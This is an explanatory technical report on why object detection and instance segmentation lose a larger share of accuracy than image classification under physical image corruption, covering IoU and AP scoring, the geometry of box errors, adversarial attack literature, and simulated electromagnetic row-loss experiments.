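# Why object detection and instance segmentation lose more accuracy than image classification when images are physically corrupted

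## The three tasks, how each is scored, and what corrupts an image

Image corruption is damage to a picture that leaves the scene itself unchanged, such as blur, sensor noise, fog, or rows of pixels lost in transmission from the camera. Computer vision models lose accuracy on corrupted images, and how much they lose may depend on the task as well as the damage. This report compares three tasks: image classification, object detection and instance segmentation.

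A street photo shows three parked cars, the second partly behind the first, and a cyclist riding past. An image classification model scores every class in its training data and returns the highest-scoring one as a single label for the whole picture, perhaps "car". That label leaves out the cyclist and the number of cars. An object detection model returns four boxes, one for each object, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An instance segmentation model also returns a mask for each object, which is the set of pixels that belong to it. The cyclist's mask excludes the road between and beside the wheels, much of which falls inside the box. Semantic segmentation, a different task, labels every pixel by class without separating one object from another, so the two overlapping cars appear as a single region.

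### Scoring the answers

Classifiers are scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images on which the highest-scoring label is the true one. Scoring a detector also requires a rule for how close a predicted box must be to the box a human annotator drew, because the two almost never coincide exactly. Closeness is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient.

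*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for diagnosing detection errors, describes the next steps in scoring. Each true object can match at most one prediction, which must have the right class and an IoU above the threshold. If several predictions qualify, the one with the largest overlap counts as correct and the others count as false positives. The evaluator then pools the predictions for one class from every test image, sorts them by confidence and works down the list. At each step, precision is the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far.

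Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Since the raw curve zigzags, the convention is to replace the precision at each recall level r with the highest precision at that recall or any greater one. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) gives this as

AP = ∫₀¹ p_interp(r) dr, where p_interp(r) = max p(r′) over all r′ ≥ r.

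Suppose a detector makes four "car" predictions for the street above. The third is a second box around the first car.

| Confidence | Object | IoU | At threshold 0.5 | Precision, recall | At threshold 0.75 | Precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first car | 0.92 | correct | 1/1, 1/3 | correct | 1/1, 1/3 |
| 0.80 | second car | 0.62 | correct | 2/2, 2/3 | false | 1/2, 1/3 |
| 0.60 | first car again | 0.70 | false | 2/3, 2/3 | false | 1/3, 1/3 |
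| 0.40 | third car | 0.81 | correct | 3/4, 3/3 | correct | 2/4, 2/3 |

At the 0.5 threshold, precision is 1 up to a recall of two thirds and 3/4 from there to full recall, so AP is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/4, or 0.917. Without the duplicate, it would have been 1. At the 0.75 threshold, the same predictions score lower because the second car's box no longer qualifies. Precision is 1 over the first third of the recall axis, 1/2 over the second and 0 over the last, so AP falls to 0.5.

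Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over classes. mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP75, which *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists as the "strict" metric, uses 0.75. mAP50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and is the main score on COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. In the example, AP is 0.917 at the three lowest thresholds, 0.5 at the next four, 0.333 at 0.85 and 0.90, and zero at 0.95, so the average is 0.54.

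*A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes that people who work with COCO often write AP where they mean mAP. Software also tends to sample the curve rather than integrate it exactly. The COCO evaluation code in EasyCV, a software library, samples precision at 101 recall levels, which would change the 0.917 above to 0.916. Differences in the overlap threshold matter more. The driving dataset KITTI requires 70 percent overlap for cars, so an AP from KITTI and an mAP50 from COCO measure different things.

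Instance segmentation is scored the same way, except that IoU compares the predicted mask with the true mask, pixel by pixel, which gives mask AP. Detectron2, another software library, computes both box AP and mask AP with COCO's metrics, so the two scores are easier to compare with each other than with top-1 accuracy.

### How the models are built

Most of these models have two main parts. The backbone turns the image into features, which are grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and larger patterns at each position. The head turns those features into an answer. A classifier outputs only labels, while a detector outputs labels and boxes. Mask R-CNN, a common instance segmentation model, adds a branch that draws a mask inside each box. One backbone design can serve all three tasks, so an experimenter can keep it fixed and change only what comes after it.

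Detectors differ mainly in how they produce boxes. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first generates region proposals, which are rectangles that probably contain an object, then assigns each proposal a class and adjusts its edges. A one-stage detector, such as RetinaNet or most of the YOLO family, predicts boxes and labels across the whole image in a single pass, without proposals. Both designs tend to produce several overlapping boxes for the same car, so they usually finish with duplicate removal (called non-maximum suppression in the literature). This step keeps the most confident box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the remaining boxes. It did not remove the extra box in the AP example.

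Transformer detectors predict a set of objects directly. DETR was the first well-known one. They use attention, which lets features from any part of the image affect the prediction for any other part. Training pairs each true object with a single prediction, so these detectors don't need a separate step to remove duplicates. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used DETR to represent transformer detectors, YOLOX to represent one-stage detectors and Faster R-CNN to represent two-stage detectors.

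### Where the damage arises

Light from the street passes through the air and a lens to a sensor, and a processor turns the sensor's readings into the image the model receives. The image can be corrupted at any point along this path. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed the ways each component of a vehicle camera can fail. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sorted corruptions by the stage that causes them and, separately, by how they look. The table draws on both papers, and on Zhang and colleagues for lost image rows.

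| Where it arises | Changes appearance | Also moves content within the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | fog, falling snow | |
| Lens | defocus, dirt, raindrops, condensation, flare | a displaced lens; jitter from optical stabilisation |
| Sensor | random noise, dead pixels, banding | wobble from reading rows one after another while something moves |
| Data transmission | strips of false colour | lost rows; dropped or repeated video frames |
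| Image processing | failed colour reconstruction or noise reduction, wrong white balance, heavy compression | uncorrected lens distortion; jitter from digital stabilisation |

In this report, physical image corruption means damage that arises in a camera's optics, sensor or signal path, by accident or by attack. Fog also corrupts images, but it falls outside this definition. Much of the evidence comes from simulated corruption, which software applies to a clean image, rather than from real fog or real camera faults.

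It is useful to separate the causes of image corruption even when their effects look alike. Becker and colleagues give the example of blur. Defocus depends on the aperture and on how far away each object is, motion blur depends on relative movement during the exposure, and the smoothing that a processor adds is often uniform across the picture. A detector that copes with simulated Gaussian blur, which blurs every part of the image equally, may still fail when the lens is out of focus.

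The same severity level can also mean different strengths in different implementations of a corruption. Becker and colleagues compared two five-level implementations of "Gaussian blur" by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is measured in decibels and is higher when an image is closer to the clean original. At level 1, one implementation scored 27.5 decibels, while the other left the image effectively unchanged. By level 5 the two were close, at 20.8 and 21.3. Even the measured change in pixel values is a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector loses. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, found that Faster R-CNN tended, if anything, to keep more of its accuracy under corruptions that changed pixel values more (the correlation was 0.45). For example, simulated fog changes the whole image but preserves local structure, whereas impulse noise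 changes only a few pixels but severely reduces accuracy.

Lost rows, in the last column of the table, can give parts of an image false colours. Each point on a colour sensor records only one colour, through a mosaic of tiny filters in which rows of green and red alternate with rows of blue and green. The processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. In the cameras that Zhang and colleagues studied, each row travels as a separate packet. If interference corrupts a packet, the receiver discards it and puts the next row in its place. From there on, the processor treats green-and-red rows as blue-and-green ones and vice versa, so the colours come out wrong until another lost row restores the alternation. Each pair of lost rows therefore produces a horizontal strip of false colour, unless the two rows are adjacent, in which case the alternation stays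 intact.

The same lost rows also shift everything below them upwards. Losing twelve rows, enough for six strips, moves an object near the bottom of the picture up by twelve pixels. If the annotated box stays where it was, a detector that places its box perfectly around a car 240 pixels tall scores an IoU of about 0.90. For a distant car 24 pixels tall, the IoU is 0.33, and the evaluator counts the correct detection as a false positive and the car as missed. The shift doesn't lower a classifier's score, since "car" is still the right label.

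Zhang and colleagues corrected for this when they trained detectors on simulated strips. They moved the centre of each box up by the number of rows lost above it and shortened the box by the number lost inside it. Without such a correction, the measured loss of accuracy reflects both damage to the image and labels that no longer fit. Becker and colleagues give the same warning about "elastic transform", a common simulated corruption that warps the image but leaves the annotations unchanged.

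### Points lost and shares lost

The two common measures of accuracy loss are the absolute drop, which is the clean score minus the corrupted score, and the relative drop, which is that difference divided by the clean score. Retention is one minus the relative drop. Michaelis and colleagues report retention, which they calculate by averaging a model's score over 15 simulated corruptions at five severities each, then dividing by its score on clean images.

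Detectors can rank differently by absolute drop than by relative drop. In their results on COCO, accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 50.6 to 32.7 for Hybrid Task Cascade and from 35.6 to 17.8 for RetinaNet. RetinaNet lost very slightly less in absolute terms, 17.8 points against 17.9, but much more in relative terms, 50 percent of its accuracy against 35 percent. Zhang and colleagues, summarising earlier attacks on cameras, use the heading "performance degradation" for both measures, so a reader has to check which one a given figure expresses.

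The relative drop is the more defensible of the two for comparing tasks, because a point of top-1 accuracy and a point of mAP are different units. But how much more detection loses than classification still depends partly on which mAP the experimenter chose. In the three-car example, if blur only loosens the second car's box from an IoU of 0.62 to 0.45, AP at the 0.5 threshold falls from 0.917 to 0.5, a relative drop of 45 percent. AP at 0.75 does not fall, because that box was already below the threshold on the clean image. Averaged over the ten thresholds, the drop is 23 percent. The classifier still labels the image "car", so its drop is zero.

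The claim examined here is that object detection and instance segmentation lose a larger share of their accuracy than image classification does when the same kind of physical corruption damages the images. Zhang and colleagues make this claim for electromagnetic interference with cameras. They think task complexity is the likely reason, because a damaged image can cause errors at more points when a model has to locate and outline objects as well as recognise them.

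## Why finding and outlining objects should be more fragile than naming a picture

Zhang and colleagues explain the greater fragility by saying that boxes and masks give attackers more opportunities. This explanation combines several arguments. Some depend only on arithmetic, others depend on how networks use pixels, and one applies only if an attacker can choose what to target.

### Several conditions at once

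A detector has to find an object, label it and box it closely enough. Suppose that each step succeeds for 90 percent of objects on clean images and 81 percent on corrupted ones, and that the three steps are independent. The joint success rate is then 0.90³ = 0.729 on clean images and 0.81³ = 0.531 on corrupted ones, a relative drop of 27 percent. A classifier only has to get the label right, so its success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.81, a relative drop of 10 percent. In general, if each of k independent steps keeps a fraction r of its clean success rate, the joint rate keeps a fraction rᵏ.

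The weak point of this argument is its assumption that finding an object, labelling it and drawing its box fail independently. Fog thick enough to hide a cyclist can make all three fail together. If the three conditions always fail on the same objects, the joint rate is 0.90 before corruption and 0.81 after, and the detector loses no more than the classifier. If they are met or missed together for half of the objects and are independent for the other half, the joint rate falls by 18 percent. The design of a two-stage detector also links the conditions, because a badly placed proposal gives the second stage the wrong pixels to label.

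If labelling and boxing errors tend to fall on the same objects, detection can even lose less accuracy than labelling. Suppose a detector looks at clean images of 100 cars and labels 90 correctly, including the 60 largest, which are the only ones it boxes accurately enough to count. Blur then makes it mislabel 20 of the smaller cars, whose boxes were already too loose. Correct labels fall from 90 to 70, a drop of 22 percent, while correct detections stay at 60. Requiring both a correct label and a good box therefore means that detection cannot succeed more often than labelling on the same objects, but it does not guarantee a larger relative drop.

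There is little direct evidence of compounding. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) compares methods for estimating objects' 3D position and orientation. The baselines find each object with Mask R-CNN and then pass the result to a separate pose estimator, while the new method does both in a single stage. Averaged over eight simulated corruptions, the single-stage method lost 14 percent of its mean performance and the two-stage baselines lost between 19 and 37 percent. Compounding would produce this pattern, but the methods also differ in other ways, and they all perform the same task, so the study doesn't compare an easy task with a hard one.

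### How far a box or an outline may slip

The overlap condition has a geometry that one can work out exactly. Let the true box be a square of side s, and let the predicted box have the same size but sit d pixels too far to one side, with d less than s. The two boxes share an area of s(s − d). Together they cover two full squares less the shared part, so

IoU = s(s − d) / (2s² − s(s − d)) = (s − d) / (s + d).

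Solving for d gives s(1 − t)/(1 + t) as the largest shift that still passes a threshold t. This shift is a third of the side s at a threshold of 0.5, a seventh at 0.75 and one thirty-ninth at 0.95.

A similar calculation works for masks. If a square mask with side s loses e pixels along every edge, its side shrinks to s − 2e and its IoU with the original mask is ((s − 2e)/s)².

| Side of the square, in pixels | Box IoU after a 4-pixel shift | Largest shift allowed at 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.95 | Mask IoU after the edge shrinks by 2 pixels |
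|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 96 | 0.92 | 32.0 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

Diagonal shifts lower IoU more, since the shared area shrinks in both directions. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection*, moved square boxes by 6 pixels along each axis. IoU fell to 0.72 for a 70-pixel box, 0.57 for a 40-pixel box and 0.33 for a 20-pixel box. *ApneaEye* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring sleep apnoea with a thermal camera, gives a more extreme case. For a box of 9 by 6 pixels, a diagonal error of one pixel lowers IoU to 0.59, and an error of two pixels lowers it to 0.35.

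These formulas give the penalty for a misplaced box, but not how often corruption misplaces one. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, measured the penalty in average precision. He took Mask R-CNN's predictions on COCO, moved every box one or two pixels in a random direction, left the labels and confidence scores unchanged, and rescored the results. He then repeated the test with the annotators' boxes in place of the predictions. The table gives the loss in percent.

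| Boxes moved | Shift | mAP50 | mAP75 | mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN's predictions | 1 pixel | 1.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Mask R-CNN's predictions | 2 pixels | 7.1 | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Annotators' boxes | 1 pixel | 3.8 | 18.7 | 23.8 |
| Annotators' boxes | 2 pixels | 13.1 | 30.6 | 41.6 |

Object size mattered as much as the formula suggests. Shifting Mask R-CNN's boxes by one pixel reduced mAP by 1.4 percent on large objects and 23.1 percent on small ones. In COCO, small objects are those that cover no more than 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-pixel square.

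The annotators' boxes lost more than the predicted ones because they start with an IoU of 1 and pass all ten thresholds, whereas many predicted boxes already fail the stricter thresholds. A detector with better boxes can therefore lose more from the same shift.

The difficult part of a mask is its edge, but an edge error of fixed width lowers IoU less on larger objects. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) explain in *Boundary IoU* that when an object doubles in width, its interior holds about four times as many pixels but its outline only twice as many. They confirmed the effect by shrinking and expanding annotated masks by set numbers of pixels. They also compared outlines that two people had drawn independently. The two lines were about as far apart on a fridge as on a wing with less than a hundredth of the fridge's area, but the IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing. If careful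 humans reach only 0.81 on a small object, a score at the 0.9 threshold is a poor measure of damage to the image. Mask R-CNN's mask of a large horse scored 0.89 despite a visibly blobby outline, so blur could soften that outline further without lowering the score much.

The difference in fragility between masks and boxes comes from the object's shape, not from the effects described so far. For a square object, a mask that shrinks by 2 pixels on every side has the same IoU as the box drawn around it. But a small aircraft seen from above might look like a plus sign, with arms 8 pixels wide in a box of 32 by 32. Its mask covers 448 pixels. Removing 2 pixels from every edge leaves 208, an IoU of 0.46, which fails even the most lenient threshold. The box around the remaining pixels has an IoU of 0.77, so it still passes at 0.75.

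For some shapes, the box loses more IoU than the mask. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) warns that for narrow diagonal objects the number of pixels in the box can change quadratically. If a model misses the last fifth of a thin pole that runs from corner to corner of its box, the mask's IoU is still 0.80, but the box's IoU drops to 0.64.

### Few pixels to go on

A classifier can gather evidence from the whole picture. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier that scores how strongly each small patch of an image supports each class, then averages the scores and ignores where the patches lie. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the right label was among BagNet's top five for 87.6 percent of images with patches 33 pixels across,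 and for 80.5 percent with patches 17 pixels across.

Averaging patch scores reduces the effect of damage that strikes patches independently. An image 224 pixels across, the size used with BagNet, holds 49 separate patches of 32 by 32 pixels. If each patch's score has independent noise of the same strength, the mean of the 49 has only a seventh as much. A distant car 32 pixels across fills only one patch, so averaging can't reduce the noise in its score. The evidence for a label may also lie outside the object. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it, so noise over the fish might not change the label.

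Averaging protects less against fog and defocus, which weaken every patch at once, because it cannot remove an error that all the patches share. The protection also depends on the network's design. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches of ImageNet pictures. With half of each image gone, DeiT-S, a small transformer, still labelled 70 percent of the pictures correctly. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, labelled only 0.1 percent correctly, even though it averages its features over the image before choosing a label. The black patches had altered the features themselves. With half of the patches missing, ResNet-50's final features had a correlation of only 0.13 with those of the intact picture, compared with 0.77 for DeiT-B, a larger relative of DeiT-S. Pooling evidence over the whole image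 therefore helps a classifier only if the damaged parts do not overwhelm the intact ones.

Small objects also lose detail inside the network. Singh and Davis (2017) explain in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* that the deeper layers of a typical convolutional backbone keep one position for every 32 pixels of the image in each direction. A small object may therefore occupy a single position. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues add that the surrounding background then contaminates the little signal that remains. Many detectors compensate by enlarging the image or using earlier, finer layers. They can also use context. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), detectors are hard to attack partly because they process the entire scene and can use the relative positions of objects in it. For example, a smudge between two parked cars is probably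 another car. Such context helps a detector label the smudge but gives much less guidance on where its edges are.

To test the effect of size on classifiers alone, Singh and Davis also shrank ImageNet pictures to between 48 and 128 pixels across, enlarged them to 224 again and gave them to a network trained on sharp images. The smaller the picture had been, the more accuracy the network lost. Since lost detail hurts classification too, part of any gap between the tasks may come from the size of the objects in the test images.

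### Extra detections and their order

Corruption can make a detector report objects that are not there, whereas a classifier always returns one label. In the three-car example, AP at the 0.5 threshold was 0.917. If a strip of false colour produced one more "car" with a confidence of 0.99, AP would fall to 0.644, a drop of 30 percent, even though the detector still found all three real cars with the same boxes. If the phantom car's confidence were 0.10, AP would not change, because the detector reaches full recall before that prediction is counted. Bolya and colleagues also note that false positives with low scores generally do less harm. One phantom hardly changes AP over a whole test set, but a corruption that added a confident phantom to every image would lower it by the full 30 percent.

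AP can also fall when no box or label changes. If the second car's confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.50, it ranks below the duplicate at 0.60, and AP falls from 0.917 to 0.833. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this mismatch between the confidence of predictions and the quality of their boxes a ranking error in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*. Top-1 accuracy is much less sensitive to such drops in confidence. The classifier's score for "car" can fall by half and the answer is still right, as long as no other class scores higher.

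How much this adds to the gap depends on how corruption changes confidence scores. If it lowers the scores of true and false predictions alike, their order stays the same, and so does AP. AP can fall when corruption lowers some scores more than others, for instance when strips cross half of the test images and miss the rest.

### More ways to fail, more boxes to fool

Zhang and colleagues' remark about opportunities for attackers has a precedent in research on adversarial perturbations, which are image changes, usually too faint to notice, that an attacker computes to make a model fail. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that detectors have "larger and varying attack surfaces" than classifiers because an attacker can target an object's existence, location or label. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most about 3 percent of the brightness range. A YOLOv3 detector that scored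 83.4 mAP on PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark, fell to 0.3 under an attack that hid objects, to 1.4 under one that invented them and to 4.6 or less under one that changed their labels.

Each route therefore works alone. But Chow and colleagues attacked no classifier, so their experiment does not show that detectors are easier to attack than classifiers. By the joint-condition argument, a wider definition of success also raises the success rate. If an attack has four independent 10 percent chances, to hide an object, invent one, move one or relabel one, it achieves at least one of them 34 percent of the time.

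An attacker can find a detector's weakest output and target it. For example, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes a mislabelling attack that works on the label part of the training objective and leaves the parts for existence and location alone. Fog and random interference cannot choose a target in this way. Zhang and colleagues compared tasks using simulated images in which the strips fell at random positions, so a wider choice of targets cannot explain the gap they measured.

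Researchers who build attacks on physical objects often conclude instead that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. Wu, Lim and colleagues explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) that a detector considers hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap any one object. If an attack suppresses one box, duplicate removal keeps another, so the attacker has to fool all of them at once, which they call much harder than fooling a single classifier. They cite earlier work in which Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 reliably recognised stop signs that attackers had altered to fool classifiers. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also calls detectors harder to attack, because the attacker must control the confidence and class scores of every box in every part of the scene.

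This redundancy can also protect against accidental damage. Suppose five candidates cover a car, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of detecting it. At least one succeeds 97 percent of the time. If corruption cuts each candidate's chance to 40 percent, at least one still succeeds 92 percent of the time. A relative loss of 20 percent per candidate therefore becomes a loss of about 5 percent per car. Finding the object is thus the least fragile of the three conditions, provided that the candidates fail independently.

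A detector's candidate boxes for the same object often don't fail independently, because they are computed from the same pixels. Wu and colleagues pasted specially trained patterns over people in COCO images and, as a control, a plain grey rectangle. For one version of Faster R-CNN, a pattern trained against it cut AP on people from 78.7 to 24.5, and the grey rectangle cut it to 45.9. A surviving candidate may also fit the object less well than the one it replaces. Redundancy then turns a missed object into a loose box, which helps at an overlap threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

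### Whether extra outputs make a network sturdier

A more radical reply is that having to produce several outputs protects a network. According to the survey of physical attacks, detectors learn more robust knowledge than classifiers because they must locate objects as well as name them. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) expressed this idea mathematically in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*.

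They define a model's vulnerability as the largest change that a perturbation of limited size can make to its loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. For a very small perturbation, this is proportional to the length of the loss's gradient, which records how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. A model with M outputs has a loss that averages M separate losses, so its gradient is the average of M gradients, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, their theorem reduces to

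vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

If the outputs are independent, ρ is zero and vulnerability shrinks as 1/√M, so four outputs halve it. If their correlation is 0.25, four outputs reduce vulnerability to 0.66 of the single-output value, and adding more can't reduce it below half that value. Mao and colleagues treat each pixel in semantic segmentation as a separate output, which implies that segmentation should be harder to attack than classification, as earlier experiments had found.

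They then trained networks on pairs of tasks from a set of 11 for indoor scenes, including semantic segmentation, depth estimation and edge detection, and attacked one task in each pair. In 90 of 110 cases, the network did better under attack than one trained only on the attacked task. The average gain was about 10 percent.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the study with 935 combinations of the same tasks and a wider range of attacks. The benefit held up when the attack had a limit on the total squared change to the image. It became unreliable when the limit applied to the largest change in any one pixel, especially when that limit exceeded 4 brightness levels out of 255, the strength at which Mao and colleagues had tested their 110 pairs. With larger networks, 80 percent of the two-task models were more vulnerable than their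 single-task counterparts when an attack targeted one task. Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that the choice of tasks matters rather than their number. A task that is easy to attack weakens the whole model. In *GAT* (2023), well-chosen extra tasks and training on attacked images raised performance under attack on a set of medical images from 50 percent, which is chance on the measure used, to 83 percent.

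So extra outputs can help, but nobody chose boxes and masks for their effect on robustness, and none of these experiments tested a detector under fog, noise or lost rows. The theorem also concerns the average loss over all outputs, whereas a detection requires several outputs to be right together. A network can have a lower average loss per output and still get at least one of them wrong more often, so Mao and colleagues' result and the joint-condition argument can both be true. Masks fall between the two cases because a mask needs enough correct pixels rather than all of them. At a threshold of 0.5, it can miss up to half of the object and still pass.

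### What differs besides the task

These mechanisms might explain little of even a large measured gap, because the usual test sets differ in more than the task. According to Singh and Davis, the median object spans 0.554 of the image in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO, which is roughly 31 percent of the image's area against 1 percent. Corruption should reduce accuracy more for small objects under either task, so this difference inflates the apparent fragility of detection.

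Detectors tested on COCO have an easier naming problem than classifiers tested on ImageNet, which should offset some of detection's extra fragility. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog, while COCO has 80 broad ones, such as "dog". Blur that erases the difference between two terrier breeds therefore causes a labeling error on ImageNet but not on COCO.

The tasks are also scored on different scales, and comparing relative drops only partly corrects for this. Borji's one-pixel shift lowered the score of perfect boxes by 23.8 percent and that of Mask R-CNN's boxes by 8.4 percent, so the same disturbance can have almost three times the measured effect depending on how good the boxes were on clean images.

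### What the arguments predict

If imprecise boxes cause the gap, losses should grow with the IoU threshold. If corruption mainly makes detectors miss objects outright, losses should be about equal at every threshold, because a missed object counts as an error at all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated attacks, three detectors without special training lost 2 to 7 percentage points more at mAP75 than at mAP50, which is consistent with the first explanation.

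Masks should lose more accuracy than boxes, at least for objects with thin parts or ragged outlines. Based on geometry, we should expect almost no difference for compact objects and a greater loss for boxes when objects are thin and diagonal. The fairest test uses a model that returns both masks and boxes, such as Mask R-CNN, so that a missed object lowers both scores equally.

Small objects should lose a larger share of accuracy than large ones under the same damage, because they have fewer pixels and tolerate only smaller errors. Their lower starting accuracy can also make their relative loss larger. DyHead, a strong detector of its time, scored 28.3 mAP on COCO's small objects and 57.5 on its large ones, so losing the same number of points would be about twice as large a relative loss for small objects.

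Finally, the gap should persist when both tasks use the same backbone, and preferably the same images and classes. If it disappears, the networks or the data caused it, not the boxes and masks. An experimenter could also test both models on whether each image contains a car, using the detector's highest "car" confidence as its answer. If the detector loses no more accuracy than the classifier on that test, but loses more when its boxes are scored, it has become worse at locating objects. If it loses more on both, it has also become worse at recognising them.

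## One corruption applied to separate models for each task

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, added simulated colour strips to the test images for five computer vision tasks and measured how much accuracy existing models lost. They concluded that detection and segmentation are the most vulnerable tasks. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, made a similar comparison with simulated lens blur, but their detectors lost almost the same share of accuracy as their classifiers.

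Both groups used separate models for each task, with different training, images and scores. Such a comparison shows how much accuracy typical models lose, but it can't by itself show that the task is the cause.

### How lost rows become a strip

The cable between a camera's sensor and its processor acts as an antenna. A strong enough radio signal can raise the voltage for a 0 enough that the receiver reads it as a 1. This corrupts the packet carrying a row of the image, and the receiver drops the row.

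Suppose a sensor has eight rows. Odd rows record green and red, even rows record blue and green, and the receiver loses rows 3 and 6.

| Position in the received image | Sensor row that ends up there | Colours that row recorded | Colours the processor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | green, red | green, red |
| 2 | 2 | blue, green | blue, green |
| 3 | 4 | blue, green | green, red |
| 4 | 5 | green, red | blue, green |
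| 5 | 7 | green, red | green, red |
| 6 | 8 | blue, green | blue, green |
| 7 and 8 | first two rows of the next frame | as expected | as expected |

In the strip formed by positions 3 and 4, the processor treats every red or blue reading as green, and every green reading as red or blue, so a green leaf looks purple. Grey surfaces tend to turn purple too, because sensors usually respond most strongly to green and processors amplify red and blue to compensate. Shapes inside the strip remain intact, apart from the missing rows.

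In general, let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the lost rows from top to bottom. For every even i, the strip between lost rows xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ fills positions xᵢ − i to xᵢ₊₁ − i − 2 of the received image. If the number of lost rows is odd, the last strip runs to the bottom edge.

Adding strips adds only a little false colour. If rows drop out at random, 2n lost rows divide the picture into 2n + 1 bands that are equally tall on average, and n of those bands have the wrong colours. One strip therefore covers a third of the picture on average, three cover 43 percent and fifteen cover 48 percent. More strips also create more boundaries between true and false colour and move objects near the bottom further up.

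### Simulated strips against real ones

To check the simulation, Zhang and colleagues showed 100 COCO photographs on a monitor and captured them with a real camera. They captured each photograph twice without interference, then again with an average of 3, 6 and 15 strips.

The camera's output did not identify the lost rows, so the researchers located them from the images. They subtracted each attacked capture from the clean one, which made rows with the wrong colours stand out as bright bands. After undoing the upward shift, they read the positions of the lost rows from the edges of the bands. They then deleted the same rows from the clean capture and compared the result with the attacked one.

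For this they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

| Images compared | SSIM before colour reconstruction | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean captures | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Real strips and simulated strips in the same places | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Real strips and simulated strips in random places | 0.5 | 0.67 |

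Before reconstruction, the simulated images matched the real ones as closely as two clean captures matched each other. The match was weaker after reconstruction, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise that the interference adds to real captures. Reconstruction turns this noise into coloured dots, with more dots when there are more strips. The simulation omits this noise, so it probably understates the damage somewhat.

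Eleven detectors and a similar number of segmentation models lost accuracy as the number of strips rose, whether the strips were real or simulated. The difference between the real and simulated sets was not significant in t-tests, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.998.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tests could have missed a real difference. They pooled the scores of very different models. If those scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference between two groups of eleven would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant in a t-test. Comparing each model's score on real strips with its own score on simulated ones would have been more sensitive. In the revised paper, which uses a different test, the lowest p-value is 0.09.

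This check did not include a classifier, which is a more important limit for the comparison between tasks. There is evidence only for detection and segmentation that real and simulated strips do similar harm, so the measured gap between those tasks and classification comes entirely from simulated images.

### Losses on five tasks

Public datasets contain finished colour pictures rather than raw sensor data, so Zhang and colleagues used a neural network called CycleISP to estimate the raw data behind each picture. They deleted rows from the estimate to produce 1 to 20 strips in random places, then reconstructed the colours.

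The classifiers labelled ImageNet pictures. The face recognition models decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and their score is the share of matching pairs they accepted at a setting that also accepts one in 10,000 non-matching pairs. The depth models estimated the distance to each point of a driving scene, and SSIM measured how closely their depth maps matched the true ones. The detection and segmentation images most likely came from COCO, as in the group's other experiments.

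| Task and score | Model | Clean | With simulated strips | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, top-1 accuracy | ResNet50 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 31% |
| | Inception v3 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 16% |
| | ViT | 0.70 | 0.55 | 21% |
| Object detection, mAP50 | YOLOv8 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 19% |
| | Mask R-CNN, boxes | 0.69 | 0.34 | 51% |
| | DETR | 0.63 | 0.31 | 51% |
| Instance segmentation, mAP50 | SOLOv2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 49% |
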